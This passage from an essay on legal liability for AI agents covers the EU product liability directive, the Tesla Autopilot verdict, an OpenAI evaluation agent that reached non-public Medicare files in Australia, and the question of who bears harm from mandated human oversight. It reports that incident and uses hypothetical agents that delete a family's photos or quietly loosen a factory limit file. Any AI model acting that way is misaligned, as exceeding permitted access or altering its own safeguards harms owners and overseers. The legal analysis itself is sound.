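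The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected that wording in May 2026, so a product launched on the 9th falls under the new rules. A 1985 directive still governs older products. EU countries had until 9 December to put the new rules into national law.

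The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An outsider would struggle to prove this about an AI model, so the directive makes proof easier in stages.

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The manufacturer must then disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. A court can protect trade secrets and can require an understandable presentation.
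3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
4. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it.
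5. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, for example because the technology is too complex, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant must still show that what the court presumes is likely.
6. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

For example, a household AI agent might delete a family's photographs while tidying a computer. The family can show that the agent was running and that the photographs are gone, then ask for its logs. With good logs, the developer might be able to prove that a family member ordered the deletion. If the developer kept no logs, it has nothing to disclose, so the presumption for withheld evidence may not apply, and the family would have to rely on the presumptions for obvious malfunction or difficulty of proof. Courts should be slow to let a developer benefit from its choice to keep poor records.

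Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. It would not have covered PocketOS's deleted customer database or Moffatt's overpriced ticket.

Unpredictability can still help the manufacturer, which is not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. EU countries may restrict this defence. Its success depends largely on how the court defines the defect. No one could have discovered the exact steps by which the agent reached the family's photographs, but a test could well have revealed a tendency to delete files without asking. If courts define defects as tendencies, the defence will rarely succeed.

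### A third of the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's attention. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car struck a parked SUV and the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

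In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together make up Tesla's share of about $129 million in total losses. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

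The claimants said the car was defective because it lacked features to prevent Autopilot from working on that kind of road, check by camera that the driver was watching, and brake for obstacles outside the lane. They also criticised Tesla's warnings. Florida courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the risk.

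*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed by four business groups in support of Tesla, argues that these features were not customary in 2019. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused false alarms. Uber's trouble with sudden braking supports the last point. But Cadillac's Super Cruise had combined a driver-facing camera with a restriction to mapped highways since 2017. A feature can be feasible long before it becomes customary, and the alternative-design test depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed.

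In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The driver's larger share of responsibility proves little by itself, because a company can cause a third of a harm and still deserve punishment for how it did so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending as of its latest entry, dated 9 July 2026.

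The jury's division of fault would matter less under the EU directive, which does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. A court that found the same defect could make the manufacturer pay all the compensation and leave it to recover the driver's share from him, so the victim would not bear the risk that the driver can't pay. On the Florida jury's figures, the manufacturer would owe $129 million instead of $42.6 million, although European courts usually award much less for similar injuries.

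### An apology without a payment

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent's task was to collect public health data. OpenAI said the agent was part of an evaluation and had accessed no personal health records.

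| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent accesses the portal |
| August | OpenAI discovers the access while reviewing earlier incidents |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the incident public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
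| 10 November | The government accepts the 18 recommendations of a rapid review |

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives dates of access and notice that are 84 days apart. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the Australian date of access.

Kwon began by apologizing and said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had seen the matter as technical and so contacted their technical counterparts. Kwon said the company now notifies affected parties before it fully understands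 an incident.

Kwon gave the kind of account that accountability requires, but admitting fault did not make OpenAI liable. To sue for negligence, Services Australia would have to show a loss that the law compensates, and the files held no personal health records. A contract claim would need a contract that covered the agent's visit. Disclosing such incidents was also voluntary, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes, so the delay broke no reporting rule.

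Criminal law is also poorly suited to these cases. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation doesn't establish that.

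The review proposed considering a new offence. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, it would apply to a company that develops an AI model that engages in harmful activity, if the company does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to find an employee who intended the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, so accepting the recommendation does not yet commit the government to a particular law. Legislation is due in 2027.

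HeadTopics predicts that companies that report promptly will receive some protection from penalties. That seems wise. OpenAI found this breach by searching its own records, and a company has less reason to search if it expects to be punished for whatever it finds. But the protection should cover only the report, so that the company can still be penalized for the lack of safeguards that made the report necessary.

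### Does a required overseer prevent harm or supply a defendant?

Legislators often respond to autonomous systems by requiring a person to oversee them, as the EU's AI Act does. Nanda Min Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* argues that this overseer can become a "liability sponge", much like the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone. An overseer will eventually break a law that demands a level of attention people can't sustain. Htin's main example is Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, after which the company settled a civil claim with the victim's family while the driver faced a criminal charge.

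Htin analyses oversight with the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm:

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Precautions rarely remove the whole risk, so a fairer comparison sets the cost of each one against the loss that it prevents.

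Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the factory's agent will loosen a limit unnoticed, causing a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is

0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 a year.

Making the limit file read-only costs $500 a year and prevents 95% of this loss, or $19,000. Paying someone to watch the agent at night costs $60,000 and prevents a third of it, or about $6,700. The factory is therefore negligent if it leaves the file open to changes, but it isn't negligent for having no one watch the agent at night. A law that requires only a human overseer would make the factory pay for the worse precaution, and a night-shift employee would be blamed when that precaution fails.

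The same reasoning supports placing liability on the party best able to prevent the harm, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". Htin thinks this is often the developer, because making a model easier to interpret is done once and should cost less than having every customer check it. But he also says that debugging a network with billions of parameters is extremely challenging, so this precaution may be expensive. His argument is much stronger for simple measures, such as shipping an agent without permission to delete anything, a default that only the developer can set. The deployer is still the only party that knows which files matter.

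Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, under which the developer would pay regardless of care. He worries that strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source projects. He proposes presuming a developer negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer followed a recognised risk-management standard. This gives developers a clear target, but it could also reward paperwork. Three people signed off on the turnover cart before the NOAA N-Prime satellite fell, and a court that looked only at the documents would have found that the procedure was followed, so a developer should also have to show the results of its checks.

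Operators should have duties too. McGee was the only person who could have looked at the road, and no manufacturer can prevent every kind of recklessness. If operators never paid for harm, careful ones would subsidise careless ones through higher prices. An operator's duty also matters most where the system can't recognise the danger. These arguments support a duty to do what a person in that job can actually do, but not liability for missing one bad request among hundreds or failing to react within a second after hours of watching.

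Htin would therefore make the deployer negligent if it had a person oversee the system without designing the job for human abilities. The deployer would have to train overseers on how the system fails, and sometimes slow the work down, for example by having judges record their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. A court can apply this idea with the substitution test. If a competent colleague would probably have failed too, the company that designed the job should pay, because the overseer has prevented little harm and mainly serves as a defendant. That arrangement suits the company well if jurors blame people more readily than machines.

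### When the deployer is small

Even the right defendant may be unable to pay damages. Reed and colleagues point out that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. A developer's standard terms may limit its liability to the fees the deployer paid over the past year, and a small deployer can usually only accept those terms or buy elsewhere.

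Suppose a court orders a small power-supply maker to pay $2 million for a house fire. The company has $300,000 in assets and $1 million of insurance, and its AI developer owes it at most $24,000 under the contract. The injured family receives

$300,000 + $1,000,000 + $24,000 = $1,324,000,

which leaves a shortfall of $676,000. If the insurer excludes harm involving AI, the family receives $324,000. A contract can divide the cost between the companies, but it can't create money that neither of them has to provide.

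Htin suggests that insurers can improve safety by charging less to companies that take precautions, and by noticing patterns of failure across many customers. Insurers need enough past claims to estimate the risk, and there are few for AI agents, so they can charge a lot or exclude the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A small deployer should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers an agent's actions, since it may otherwise learn of an exclusion only after a loss.

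Under the EU directive, if the family can show that the AI agent was itself defective, it can claim directly from the agent's developer, and the limit in the developer's contract with the power-supply maker does not apply to the family. When two companies are liable for the same damage, the family can collect the full amount from either. The developer could therefore pay for a small customer's careless configuration as well as the agent's defect, and might respond by raising prices or refusing such customers. It can also reduce that risk with safer default permissions, which a small deployer is unlikely to design for itself.
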